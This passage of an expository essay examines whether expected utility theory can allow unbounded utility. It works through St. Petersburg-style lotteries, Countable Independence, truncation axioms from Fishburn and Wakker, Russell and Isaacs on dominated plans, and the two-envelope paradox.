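The factor of two isn't essential either. Suppose the agent always prefers a gamble with a 99% chance of the next outcome and a 1% chance of X₀ to the current outcome for certain. By the same argument, the lottery that gives X₀ with probability 0.01, and each later outcome with 99% of the probability of the one before, is then worse than itself. So every such sequence must reach an outcome at which the agent no longer prefers the gamble. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas give a similar argument about the implications of bounded utility.

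An agent can avoid the contradiction by rejecting Dominance and treating all lotteries with infinite expected utility as incomparable. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, because such an agent wouldn't care whether a St. Petersburg game paid an extra dollar in every case, or whether the chances of all its good outcomes doubled. Ignoring small probabilities also violates Dominance, even for mixtures of finitely many lotteries, since mixing can make a probability small enough for the agent to ignore.

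### Arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad outcomes

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a much weaker form of dominance leads to a contradiction. Suppose an agent who values money linearly tosses a coin until it lands heads. The agent wins $1 if this takes one toss, loses $3 if it takes two, wins $9 for three, loses $27 for four, and so on. The expected payoff is undefined because the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite.

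Suppose a friend sees the result and tells the agent whether the first head came on toss 1 or 2, 3 or 4, 5 or 6, and so on. If it was toss 1 or 2, the agent has a 2/3 chance of winning $1 and a 1/3 chance of losing $3, an expected loss of 33 cents. If it was toss 3 or 4, the expected loss is $3, and if it was toss 5 or 6, it is $27. Whatever the friend says, the agent would rather not have played, so the game seems worse than not playing.

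Now suppose the friend instead says whether the first head came on toss 1, on toss 2 or 3, on toss 4 or 5, and so on. If it was toss 1, the agent has won $1. If it was toss 2 or 3, the agent has a 2/3 chance of losing $3 and a 1/3 chance of winning $9, an expected gain of $1. If it was toss 4 or 5, the expected gain is $9. Whatever the friend says, the agent is glad to have played, so the game seems better than nothing, but it can't be both better and worse than nothing.

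The proof uses what Christiano calls Weak Dominance. If every component of a countable mixture is better than some fixed outcome, the mixture is better than that outcome, and if every component is worse, the mixture is worse. This principle only compares mixtures with fixed outcomes, so treating lotteries with infinitely many outcomes as incomparable with each other doesn't block the proof. The proof still works if we require only that a mixture be better than winning nothing when every component is better than, say, winning 50 cents, and worse than that when every component is worse than losing 50 cents.

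Christiano later became more sympathetic to violations of dominance, and gave a version of the argument that relies on a principle he finds even harder to reject. An agent who is indifferent between X and every component of a mixture must be indifferent between X and the mixture. Let the payoffs be +$1, −$2, +$4, −$8 and so on, for a game that ends on toss 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Suppose the agent gets a hint that the game ended on toss 1 or 2, on toss 3 or 4, and so on. Every possible hint leaves an expected payoff of zero, so the game is as good as nothing. Now suppose the possible hints are instead that the game ended on toss 1, on toss 2 or 3, on toss 4 or 5, and so on. The agent wins $1 if the game ended on toss 1, and every other hint leaves an expected payoff of zero. The game is then a coin toss between $1 and something as good as nothing, so it must be better than nothing, which contradicts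 the first result.

### Christiano's weaker assumptions

We can also avoid the first contradiction by treating all infinitely good lotteries as equally good. This violates Dominance, which requires a strict preference, but is compatible with a weaker version. The weaker version says that if every component of one mixture is at least as good as the corresponding component of another, the first mixture is at least as good as the second. In a follow-up post, Christiano shows that this version is also incompatible with unbounded utility, given transitivity and the principle that if B is better than A, a mixture of the two is better than A and worse than B.

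The proof uses two lotteries over the same sequence of outcomes:

L = (1/3)X₀ + (2/9)X₁ + (4/27)X₂ + (8/81)X₃ + …

M = (1/9)X₀ + (8/27)X₁ + (16/81)X₂ + (32/243)X₃ + …

In L, each outcome is two-thirds as likely as the one before. L is equivalent to a 75% chance of M and a 25% chance of X₀. Christiano derives from the same assumptions that M is better than X₀, so M must be better than L.

But L is also at least as good as M. Replacing X₁ with X₀ in L makes it no better. We can then pair each remaining outcome with an equal probability of X₀, and replace each of these coin tosses with the outcome one step down the sequence. A coin toss between X₀ and X₂ becomes X₁, one between X₀ and X₃ becomes X₂, and so on. Each of these replacements makes the lottery worse, because every outcome is more than twice as good as the one before, and the result is exactly M. So M would have to be both better than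 L and no better than L.

An agent who treats all infinitely good lotteries as equal doesn't care whether it gets such a lottery for certain or has only a 1% chance of it, so it must reject the principle about mixtures of two lotteries.

The follow-up post also strengthens the result about good and bad outcomes. Let the payoffs be +$1, −$2, +$7, −$14, +$31, −$62 and so on. Every hint of the first kind leaves an expected payoff of $0, and every hint of the second kind leaves $1. Suppose a mixture of lotteries that are all at least as good as X must be at least as good as X, and likewise for lotteries that are at most as good. Then the game is at most as good as $0 and at least as good as $1, so by transitivity $0 would be at least as good as $1.

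An agent can avoid these last results by allowing arbitrarily good outcomes but not arbitrarily bad ones, or the reverse. This asymmetry seems arbitrary for most values that people consider unbounded, such as the number of happy or unhappy lives. The other way to avoid them is to deny that the agent must rank the lotteries. Christiano assumes preferences over every probability distribution on outcomes, an even stronger assumption than Fishburn's closure under countable mixtures. His results show that many people who accept unbounded utility and rank all lotteries must give up something more basic than the Archimedean axiom.

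### Infinitely better outcomes

Christiano also considers a weaker definition of unbounded utility. For every n, there must be some outcome so good that a 1/n chance of it, with X₀ otherwise, is better than a sure X₁. This isn't enough for a contradiction. Maggie, who prefers any chance of going to the aquarium to a sure visit to the park, satisfies both this definition and Countable Independence. She satisfies the definition because the aquarium meets the condition for every n.

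Bounded lexicographic utilities can represent her preferences. We assign the aquarium the pair (1, 0), the park (0, 1) and staying at home (0, 0). The value of a lottery is the pair of expectations, which here are the probabilities of the aquarium and the park. We compare lotteries by their first numbers and use the second numbers only to break ties. A 1% chance of the aquarium, with home otherwise, has the value (0.01, 0), which beats a sure visit to the park at (0, 1). Moving a 50% chance from home to the park then raises the value to (0.01, 0.5). Assigning each outcome a single real number could not represent these preferences, because the park would have to be worth more than home but less than every positive fraction of the aquarium's value.

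Maggie satisfies Countable Independence. When each component of a countable mixture is replaced with one that is at least as good, no component's first number falls, so the mixture's first number doesn't fall either. If it rises, the mixture is better. If it stays the same, no component with positive probability can have changed its first number, so the second numbers decide, and the same reasoning applies to them. This works because the numbers are bounded. If the mixture's first number could be infinite, a component could improve without changing it.

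By Russell's representation theorem, any ranking of all discrete lotteries has this form if it satisfies Countable Independence, though the lists may have more than two numbers.

Every number in the list must be bounded, including the less important ones. Suppose Maggie's city has infinitely many parks, with the values (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 4) and so on. She would give up any of these parks for the slightest chance of the aquarium, but that doesn't affect how she compares lotteries over parks alone. A St. Petersburg lottery over the parks would be better than every park, but under Countable Independence, no discrete lottery can be better than all of its outcomes.

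Russell proves a more general version that doesn't use real numbers. Suppose the lotteries P₁, P₂, P₃, … are all better than some baseline, and each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from that baseline. Let W give P₁ with probability 1/2, P₂ with probability 1/4, P₃ with probability 1/8 and so on. Since P₄ is at least twice as good as P₃, a 1/16 chance of P₄ is worth at least as much as a 1/8 chance of P₃. The same is true of a 1/32 chance of P₅, a 1/64 chance of P₆ and so on. The eight lotteries from P₄ to P₁₁ therefore contribute at least as much as P₃ for certain, and the rest make W strictly better than P₃. The same argument works for every Pₙ, using the next 2ⁿ lotteries. So W is better than each of its components, and replacing every component with W should give a better lottery. But that lottery is just W, so W would be better than itself.

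The proof of the representation theorem uses this result to find the numbers, starting with the most important. Because no sequence of lotteries can keep doubling in value, some difference in value is large enough to serve as a unit for all the others. For Maggie, this could be the difference between the aquarium and home. Measuring every lottery in this unit gives the first number. Some lotteries tie on this number even though the agent prefers one to another, because the difference between them is infinitely small compared with the unit. For Maggie, the park and home are such a pair. The proof repeats the procedure for these smaller differences until none are left.

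Without the Archimedean axiom, then, Countable Independence allows infinite differences in value but still rules out finite differences that keep doubling. According to Russell, Alan Hájek and Harris Nover suggested that giving up the Archimedean axiom could deal with the St. Petersburg game. This doesn't work for an agent who keeps Countable Independence, which excludes the game even without the Archimedean axiom.

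Russell thinks there are strong arguments for Countable Independence as a requirement of rationality, while the Archimedean axiom may be only a convenient simplification. If so, a rational agent avoids the problems of the St. Petersburg game but may still face those of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite cost of believing in God. Maggie is in this position, since she would give up a guaranteed visit to the park for a one in a trillion chance of seeing the aquarium.

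## Can expected utility theory be kept with an unbounded utility function?

The proofs in the previous section all require the agent to rank lotteries like the St. Petersburg game. An agent who wants to keep both the axioms and an unbounded utility function can refuse to rank these lotteries. The simplest way is to rank only lotteries whose expected utility is finite.

Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility to an agent. The agent ranks every lottery whose expected gains and expected losses are both finite, and has no preferences about any other lottery. This excludes the St. Petersburg game but still includes many lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. For example, the agent can rank a lottery that pays n dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ for each positive whole number n, which has an expected payoff of $2. The agent can also rank a lottery with normally distributed payoffs, although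 its possible gains and losses are unlimited.

As before, a mixture of two lotteries in the set is also in the set, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still applies. Conditioning a lottery in the set on an event of positive probability also gives a lottery in the set. For example, if a lottery never loses money and has an expected payoff of $2, then its expected payoff given an event of probability 1% is at most $200.

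The set of lotteries an agent can rank depends on the agent's utility function. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility can rank the St. Petersburg game, but one who values money linearly can't. Choosing the set doesn't determine how the agent ranks the infinite lotteries in it, so expected utility still requires further axioms.

### Fishburn's theorem for unbounded utility

In 1975 Fishburn gave axioms that are necessary and sufficient for an agent to maximise expected utility, with every expectation finite, whether or not u is bounded. Spinu and Wakker restate his Theorem 3, which covers countably additive lotteries. It makes these assumptions about the set of lotteries:

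- The set contains every sure outcome and every mixture of two of its members.
- If the set contains P, it also contains P conditional on any interval of the agent's ranking that has positive probability, such as all outcomes better than x and worse than y.
- The agent's preferences on the set satisfy the three basic axioms, so there is an affine functional U.

This list does not include closure under countable mixtures. The theorem then uses two axioms: A4b, the dominance axiom that compares a lottery with sure outcomes, ties included, and a truncation axiom. The truncation axiom requires that if P is better than some simple lottery Q, there is an outcome x such that P, conditional on giving nothing better than x, is still at least as good as Q. Likewise, if P is worse than Q, there is an outcome y such that P, conditional on giving nothing worse than y, is still at most as good as Q. Given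 the assumptions about the set, U(P) is the expected utility of P for every lottery P in the set if and only if both axioms hold.

An example shows why dominance isn't enough. Let the outcomes be 1, 2, 3 and so on, with u(x) = x. For each lottery P, multiply the probability of a prize above k by 2ᵏ and let k go to infinity. The agent ranks only lotteries that have a finite expected payoff and for which this limit exists and is finite. The agent's values are

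U(P) = expected payoff of P + d × the limit,

where d is a positive number, say 10. The limit is 0 for every simple lottery, because a simple lottery has a largest prize. Let G be the lottery that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability of a prize above k is 1/2ᵏ, so the limit is 1. The expected payoff of G is 2, but the agent values it at 12.

These values satisfy A4b. If a lottery is certain to pay at least y, its expected payoff is at least y, and the bonus can only add to that. If a lottery is certain to pay at most y, the bonus is 0 and the expected payoff is at most y. But the agent prefers G to a sure 11, even though G pays 11 or more only about once in a thousand plays.

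The truncation axiom rules this out. Since the agent prefers G to a sure 3, the axiom requires that for some k, G conditional on paying at most k is at least as good as a sure 3. But these truncated lotteries have no bonus, and their expected payoffs are all below 2. With k = 10, for example, the expected payoff is 1.99.

The same reasoning gives a proof for lotteries over whole-number prizes. Split P into the prizes up to k and a tail above k. By dominance, the tail is worth at least 1, so U(P) is at least what the prizes up to k contribute to the expected utility. Since this holds for every k, the expected utility of P is finite and at most U(P). Suppose U(P) is greater than the expected utility. Then some simple lottery Q has a value between the two, and by the truncation axiom some truncated version of P is at least as good as Q. But removing the best prizes can't raise the expected utility,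 so every truncated version is worse than Q, which is a contradiction.

This agent, like the earlier one who cared only about the chances of enormous prizes, can keep its bonus only because it ranks so few lotteries. Spinu and Wakker show that the truncation axiom follows from stochastic dominance if the set of ranked lotteries is rich enough, as it is under the moment conditions of Delbaen and colleagues. David Dillenberger and Vijay Krishna later gave a short proof that preferences can have an expected utility representation with a continuous, unbounded u.

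### Truncation by capping

Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, truncates a lottery by moving all the probability above x to x, as if the bank had capped the prize, whereas Fishburn discards the outcomes above x and rescales the remaining probabilities. Wakker's axiom, truncation-continuity, requires that if P is better than a simple lottery Q, then some capped version of P is also better than Q. If P is worse than Q, then P must also remain worse after all its outcomes below some level are raised to that level.

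This condition holds for a lottery exactly when its expectation is finite. Capping G at 10 lowers its expected payoff by only 0.002, and we can make the reduction as small as we like by raising the cap. Any cap on the St. Petersburg game lowers its expected payoff by an infinite amount.

The two methods give different results for lotteries that are only finitely additive. In an example of Wakker's, the outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises their expectation. A lottery gives 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise gives one of the numbers 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each with probability 0. For any positive number, however small, the lottery gives less than that number with probability 1/2. Its expectation is therefore 1/2, and the agent prefers a sure 3/4. If we discard all outcomes below 0.1, the truncated lottery gives 1 with probability 1, so the agent prefers it to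 3/4. The same happens for any other positive cutoff. So Fishburn's simpler truncation axiom fails, although the agent maximises expected utility. If we instead raise all outcomes below 0.1 to 0.1, the expectation is 0.55, and the agent still prefers the sure 3/4.

Wakker's theorem for lotteries also requires less of the set of lotteries. The set must contain all simple lotteries and enough capped versions of each of its members, but it needn't contain mixtures of its infinite lotteries. Independence and the Archimedean axiom have to hold only for simple lotteries. The theorem adds a dominance condition similar to Savage's P7 and requires every lottery to be exactly as good as some simple one. An agent who satisfies these conditions and truncation-continuity maximises expected utility, and every expectation is finite. Wakker gives an example of an agent who satisfies all the axioms and values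 money linearly, which shows that the axioms, unlike Savage's, don't force utility to be bounded.

### Which lotteries have a finite expectation?

The restriction to finite expected utility looks circular. Preferences are supposed to determine the utility function, but we need the utility function to know which lotteries the agent has preferences about. In a 1970 textbook, the statistician Morris DeGroot dealt with this by first deriving utilities from preferences over simple lotteries, and then using those utilities to pick out the lotteries with finite expected utility. Wakker objects that one can't test the resulting conditions directly on preferences.

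Wakker's procedure for deciding which lotteries to admit uses only preferences. The agent admits a lottery L that has a worst outcome if some simple lottery is better than every simple lottery that L dominates. G passes this test, because every simple lottery that it dominates has an expected payoff of at most 2, and a sure 3 is better than all of them. The St. Petersburg game fails, because no simple lottery is better than all the versions of the game that stop paying after finitely many tosses. The agent admits a lottery that has a best outcome if some simple lottery is worse than every simple lottery that dominates it. The agent admits a lottery that is unlimited in both directions if its capped versions pass.

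Sometimes we can identify admissible lotteries while knowing very little about the utility function. According to Wakker, Terence Ryan pointed this out in 1974, in an exchange with Kenneth Arrow about unbounded utility. Suppose the outcomes are nonnegative sums of money and the agent is risk-averse, so that u is increasing and concave. Then every lottery with a finite expected payoff has a finite expected utility.

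If a utility function is concave, a lottery with a finite expected payoff cannot have an infinitely large expected utility, because a concave function never rises above its tangents, which are straight lines. Cramer's square root, for example, is never greater than (1 + x)/2, its tangent at 1, so a lottery with an expected payoff of $100 has an expected square root of at most 50.5. A finite expected payoff is not necessary, however, since the St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected payoff and a finite expected logarithm.

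If losses have no limit, a finite expected payoff rules out an expected utility of +∞ but not −∞. Suppose an agent values a gain of x dollars at x and a loss of y dollars at −(y + y²), which is concave. A lottery that loses 1.5ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, has an expected loss of $3, but the expected square of the loss is infinite, so the expected utility is −∞. Someone who advises a risk-averse client about such lotteries must know how quickly the client's utility falls as losses grow.

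### Savage's theorem without all the acts

Wakker also extends Savage's theorem to unbounded utility. The agent ranks all acts with finitely many consequences but only some of the others. Wakker keeps Savage's axioms P1, P4 and P5, restricts P2, P3 and P6 to acts with finitely many consequences, and modifies P7. He adds two conditions for unbounded acts. Every act the agent ranks must be as good as some act with finitely many consequences, and preferences must be truncation-continuous.

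The first of these conditions blocks the proof that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility. That proof uses an act f that is better than every consequence. An act with finitely many consequences is never better than its best consequence, so no such act is as good as f. The condition therefore excludes f from the acts the agent ranks.

Truncation-continuity is needed to handle acts whose expected gains and expected losses are both infinite. Without it, an agent could satisfy the first condition by ranking such an act equal to getting nothing. The act would then be better than a sure loss of $1, so truncation-continuity requires some version with capped gains to be better than that loss too. But capping the gains leaves the expected losses infinite, which makes every capped version worse than any sure loss. So the agent can't rank the act.

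Wakker concludes that "what is wrong with Savage's axioms" is mainly the requirement to rank every act. He agrees with Robert Aumann and David Schmeidler that completeness over a large set of alternatives is the most questionable assumption in decision theory. The theorem shows that relaxing completeness is enough to allow unbounded utility, but dropping P7 also allows it, so this doesn't show that completeness is the mistake. The case for relaxing completeness instead is that without P7 we lose expected utility for acts with infinitely many consequences, whereas Wakker's agent keeps it for every act it ranks.

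*Simple axioms for countably additive subjective probability* (Kopylov, 2010) replaces P6 and P7 with a modified form of Arrow's Monotone Continuity. Arrow's axiom concerns a sequence of events, each contained in the one before, that have no state in common. If f is better than g, then changing either act to a fixed consequence x on a late enough event in the sequence must leave f better than g. For an act with unbounded gains, we can take the events "the act gives more than $1", "more than $2" and so on. No state belongs to all of these events, so an agent who prefers the act to g must still prefer it when we replace all gains above some large enough amount with nothing. The axiom therefore has the effect of a truncation condition, and it also makes the probabilities countably additive. Kopylov's theory allows acts with infinitely many consequences and unbounded utility.

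Theorems about acts also apply to lotteries. Spinu and Wakker let the state be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so a lottery with a 30% chance of $100 is an act that pays $100 if the number is below 0.3. They show that Kopylov's theorem implies the results of Delbaen and colleagues.

Another option is to keep the troublesome acts but allow some of them to be incomparable. Toulet (1986), in *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions*, follows Savage but drops the "too strong hypothesis of a complete ordering among the decisions". Wakker knew of no other attempt to extend preferences under uncertainty to acts with infinite or undefined expectations. He thought Toulet's attempt left many problems open, such as how to define which acts may be compared and what to do if utility is unbounded in both directions.

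### Infinite games as limits

Kennaway's post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes revising Savage's axioms to admit some infinite expectations. Savage starts from all acts, while Kennaway starts from acts with finitely many consequences and adds infinite acts as limits of these. Mathematicians define integrals in a similar way, starting with simple functions, extending the definition by taking limits, and accepting that some functions have no integral. The sine function, for instance, has an integral over every finite interval but none over the whole real line. By analogy, the fact that some acts have no expected utility need not be a reason to bound utility.

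Under these axioms, a game that pays n units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ has a finite value, and the St. Petersburg game has an infinite one. A St. Petersburg game in which every second prize is a loss isn't the limit of finite acts in the required sense, so the agent doesn't rank it. Every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies the revised ones, with the same probabilities and utilities.

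Allowing infinite values has two drawbacks. First, adding one unit of utility to every prize in the St. Petersburg game leaves its value infinite, so the agent is indifferent between the original game and the improved one. Kennaway accepts this and argues that intuition is a poor guide to infinite games. Second, Savage's P2 fails. Suppose one act gives $2 on heads and another gives $1, and both give the St. Petersburg game on tails. Both acts have infinite value, so the agent is indifferent between them. If both instead give nothing on tails, the agent prefers the first. P2 rules out this change in preference because the two acts give the same outcome as each other on tails in both cases.

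One critic compared the proposal to getting around Arrow's impossibility theorem by excluding the elections that cause trouble. People can have preferences about the excluded games and may give some credence to being offered one. Kennaway replied that the new axioms exclude less than Savage's, since they allow every preference that Savage allows, and more. Both are right, because the two theories exclude different things. Savage lets the agent rank any assignment of dollar prizes to states but rules out valuing dollars linearly, while Kennaway allows linear value but then leaves some of those assignments unranked. Kennaway's axioms are also less well established than Wakker's. The first version of the proof had gaps, and although Kennaway says that later work filled them, a couple of journals rejected the paper.

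The decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker also allows unbounded utility, according to Kennaway. In that theory, agents rank propositions about how the world might be, so the available gambles are part of the world and the theory doesn't construct new ones. Every proposition the agent ranks has a finite utility, but these utilities have no upper or lower limit. The agent never has to rank the St. Petersburg game, because no proposition describes it.

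### What the restriction costs

In all of these theories, the set of lotteries with a finite value is not closed under countable mixtures. Suppose a company tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the company gives the agent a share whose payoff is normally distributed with a mean of 2ⁿ dollars and a standard deviation of $1. An agent who values money linearly can rank all of these shares, since they are worth $2, $4, $8 and so on. Before the first toss, the agent faces a mixture of them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This mixture has an infinite expected payoff, so it isn't in the set.

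The agent knows the share will be worth at least $2 however the coin lands, but has no preference between the share and a single dollar. This violates none of Wakker's axioms, because they apply only to lotteries in the set, but taking the share seems obviously right. Kennaway's agent prefers the share to the dollar, but can't distinguish the share from a worse deal that is also infinitely valuable.

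The restriction also affects ordinary choices. A one in a billion chance of playing the St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected payoff, so if we add that chance to both options in a choice between an apple and a pear, neither option remains in the set. The strategy therefore works only if the agent assigns zero probability to such games and to anything else with an infinite expectation.

### Must an agent rank countable mixtures?

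Critics of Christiano's proof have argued that it relies on an extra assumption, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require an agent to rank countable mixtures. They think unbounded utility is harmless as long as extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are unlikely enough for expected utility to converge. Christiano agrees that one can reasonably reject his assumption that the agent has preferences over all probability distributions. He thinks that people with unbounded utilities should go further and doubt whether probability distributions are the right way to represent uncertainty.

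His reason is that the problem also arises with beliefs about the real world. A person who cares about the number of happy people, without limit, already has beliefs about how many there will be, and Christiano thinks the expected number is infinite, like the expected payoff in the St. Petersburg game. For it to be finite, the probability of at least N happy people must eventually shrink faster than 1/N. But a short description can specify a universe with unimaginably many people, and it's hard to see why such universes should be improbable in proportion to their size. The expected number is provably infinite under universal priors, a formal model of ideal belief that a later section explains.

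Some critics reply that good reasoning may give such possibilities much lower probabilities than their short descriptions suggest. One proposal is a "leverage penalty", which makes it very unlikely that any one person's decision affects an enormous number of people. The critics are tentative about this and admit they don't know how to set the penalty correctly. Christiano objects that even if I am unlikely to hold a uniquely important position, the stakes could be just as large. A universe with that many people could also consist of people in ordinary positions who make similar decisions for similar reasons, and my decision would then be evidence about all of theirs. Penalising the size of the universe itself would require a different justification.

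One could also argue from physics that the number of possible outcomes is finite. If a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, and we can only ever affect a finite region, then every lottery we face is simple and no expectation diverges. But this requires certainty about the physics. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a theory without such a limit must still assign probabilities to the numbers of people that theory allows.

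The critics have the stronger argument about the axioms, because the case for Independence and the Archimedean axiom doesn't require an agent to rank every countable mixture. Christiano's point about beliefs is harder to answer, because an agent has to act on its own beliefs even if it can decline to rank a lottery in a thought experiment. If those beliefs give every available action infinite expected utility, the theorems of Fishburn and Wakker don't cover even a choice between an apple and a pear.

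## Do agents with unbounded utility make choices they can foresee to be bad?

An agent with unbounded utility can also rank the St. Petersburg game rather than leave it unranked. Lin, who values money linearly, prefers a ticket for the game to any finite sum. Russell and Isaacs show that she will make a plan, abandon it halfway for a reason she could have predicted, and end up worse off than if she had done nothing.

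### Lin's trade

Lin owns ticket A, for one St. Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers Lin $100 plus ticket B, for a separate game with its own coin, in exchange for ticket A. The ride there and back costs $50. Both tickets have the same chances of the same prizes, so the trip looks like a profit of $50, and Lin goes.

On the doorstep, she sees on her phone that ticket B's first head came on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16 and the swap would give her $116. But she still doesn't know what A will pay, so to her it is worth more than any finite sum. She keeps A and goes home $50 poorer.

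Lin can stay at home, which leaves her with A, or go and learn what B pays. If she goes, she can then trade, which leaves her with B plus $50, or keep her ticket, which leaves her with A minus $50. Before setting out, she ranks going and trading above staying, and staying above going and keeping. But she will refuse the trade whatever she learns, because every prize B can pay is finite. She therefore ends up following the plan she ranked last. Staying at home dominates that plan, since it leaves her $50 richer however the two games turn out, and no other plan dominates staying at home.

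The story works even if the tickets aren't equally good, as long as B plus $50 is better than A. If it isn't, then A plus $50 is better than B, and the same thing happens with the roles of A and B reversed.

### Paying not to know

Lin could stay at home, since she can foresee that she would refuse the trade. But planning around her own future choices causes a problem in a variant of the story. Now the owner of B is on his way to Lin, and she can pay $50 to prevent the visit. If they meet, he will tell her what ticket A pays and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100.

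Once Lin knows what A pays, she will accept the trade, because A will then be worth a finite sum and B more than any finite sum. So she expects a meeting to leave her with B minus $100. She now considers this worse than A minus $50, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. But she could have gone to the meeting, refused the trade and kept both A and her $50.

Lin pays to avoid free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that an ordinary maximiser of expected utility never has a reason to do this. Such an agent can choose whatever is best given the answer she receives, and on average this is at least as good as choosing without the answer. The theorem assumes, among other idealisations, that the agent can tell exactly what she has learned.

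Russell and Isaacs add an argument from Frank Arntzenius about advice. Suppose a friend shares Lin's beliefs and values and has seen what B pays, but can tell her only what to do. It seems obvious that she should follow the friend's advice. The friend will tell her to keep A whatever B pays, but before the trip, Lin would rather commit to trading.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs trace all of this to one principle that Lin violates. Divide the possible states of the world into finitely or countably many mutually exclusive events, each with positive probability. The Countable Sure Thing Principle has two parts:

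- If option B is at least as good as option A given each event, then B is at least as good as A.
- If B is also better than A given at least one of the events, then B is better than A.

With only finitely many events, this principle is equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, given some background assumptions. For lotteries, it becomes Countable Independence. The principle is stronger than the rule that an agent should prefer an option that is certain to turn out better, because it applies whenever B is the better gamble given each event, even if B may turn out worse than A in some states.

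Lin violates the principle because it requires her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible. We can first divide the states by the toss on which ticket A's first head comes. Given that it comes on toss 4, A is worth $16, and Lin prefers B. The same holds for every other toss, so the principle requires her to prefer B to A. We can also divide the states by the toss on which B's first head comes. Given any of these tosses, Lin prefers A, so the principle also requires her to prefer A to B.

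If the expected payoffs were finite, this couldn't happen. The expected payoff of B is the average of its expected payoffs given each event, weighted by the events' probabilities, and the same is true of A. The two averages couldn't each be higher than the other.

Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that the principle is false. Russell and Isaacs think this is a mistake, because some of the best arguments for Savage's finite principle also support the countable one. An agent who violates the finite principle can also end up following a dominated plan or paying to avoid information, and these arguments don't depend on how many answers a question has.

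### No fair price in any kind of money

As an earlier section explained, Lin's ticket has no fair price, because every finite sum is too little and anything she values above every finite sum is too much. One might hope that a richer number system would supply a price. The hyperreal numbers, for example, include infinite numbers that are larger than every ordinary number but can still be added, halved and compared.

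But if H is an infinite number, H dollars is too much for the ticket, and so is every other infinite sum, even H/1,000 dollars. Every finite sum is too little, and no number lies between the finite and the infinite ones, so no sum of money is a fair price. Another St. Petersburg ticket might be a fair price, but its payoff isn't certain.

This means that no theory can represent Lin if it gives each outcome a utility, calculates a value of the same kind for each lottery and ranks lotteries by these values. According to Russell and Isaacs, this holds whether the utilities are real numbers, hyperreal numbers or something more exotic. The missing price and the dominated plans have the same source, since Countable Independence excludes both.

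### Tickets with the same chances and different values

So far, the two tickets have depended on independent coins. *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 2009) considers tickets that depend on the same coin. It uses de Finetti's theory, in which an agent has a fair price for each gamble, at which she is willing to buy or sell it. If a gamble is worth more to her than any finite sum, she is willing to buy it at every finite price. If she accepts each of finitely many trades singly, she must also accept them all together. Her prices are coherent if no such package of trades guarantees a loss.

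Let Z be an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket, which pays 2ⁿ dollars if the first head comes on toss n. The payments on two other tickets, X₁ and X₂, depend on n and on the toss of a second coin. If the second coin lands heads, X₁ pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars and X₂ pays $2. If it lands tails, the payments are swapped. The table shows the payments when the second coin lands heads.

| First head on toss | Z | X₁ | X₂ | X₁ + X₂ | Z + Z |
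|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $4 | $2 | $6 | $4 |
| 2 | $4 | $8 | $2 | $10 | $8 |
| 3 | $8 | $16 | $2 | $18 | $16 |
| 4 | $16 | $32 | $2 | $34 | $32 |

X₁ pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. It therefore has the same distribution as Z, and so does X₂. But X₁ and X₂ together always pay $2 more than twice what Z pays.

Suppose an agent is indifferent among all three tickets. If she holds X₁ and X₂, she is willing to swap each for a copy of Z, which leaves her $2 poorer for certain. To avoid this loss, she must value X₁ and X₂ together at $2 more than two copies of Z, so she can't be indifferent to both swaps. For example, she may value X₁ and X₂ at $1 more than Z each, although all three tickets have the same chances of the same prizes.

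The theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern assumes that only the probabilities of the outcomes matter. Under de Finetti's conditions, an agent who values money linearly and ranks St. Petersburg tickets has to give up that assumption. Seidenfeld and colleagues see no way to avoid this by weakening de Finetti's idea of coherence further. According to Russell and Isaacs, the philosopher Christopher Meacham uses the same argument against the requirement that an agent rank every pair of options. Lin can't avoid her problem by valuing tickets with the same distribution differently, because it arises whichever of her two tickets is better.

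A similar construction applies to gambles with finite expectations. Let X pay n dollars if the first head comes on toss n, so its expected payoff is $2. The previous section described an agent who valued this lottery at $12 because she added a bonus for the chances of enormous prizes. Again toss a second coin, and let W₁ pay n + 1 dollars on heads and $1 on tails, while W₂ does the reverse. Both have the same distribution as X, and together they always pay $2 more than X. An agent who prices all three at $12 will buy W₁ and W₂ for $24 and sell X for $12, paying a net $12 for a certain $2. To be coherent, a shared price p for the three tickets must satisfy 2p = p + 2, so p must be $2, the expected payoff. An agent who values money linearly can therefore avoid this loss by ranking only lotteries with finite expectations and pricing each at its expected payoff.

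### The two-envelope paradox

A related puzzle shows that an agent can reach contradictory conclusions about what to choose without ever ranking a lottery that has an infinite expectation. *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers 2002) describes the usual version. One of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. You receive envelope A and may switch to B. If A contains x dollars, B seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, for an average of 5x/4. Since this holds for every x, you should switch without looking. But by the same argument, you should then switch back.

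The arithmetic is flawed because the odds can't be even for every x. If they were, the pairs ($1, $2), ($2, $4), ($4, $8) and so on would all be equally probable. No countably additive distribution allows this, just as none gives every whole number the same chance. But the paradox can still arise with proper probabilities, as Broome (1995) showed in *The two-envelope paradox*.

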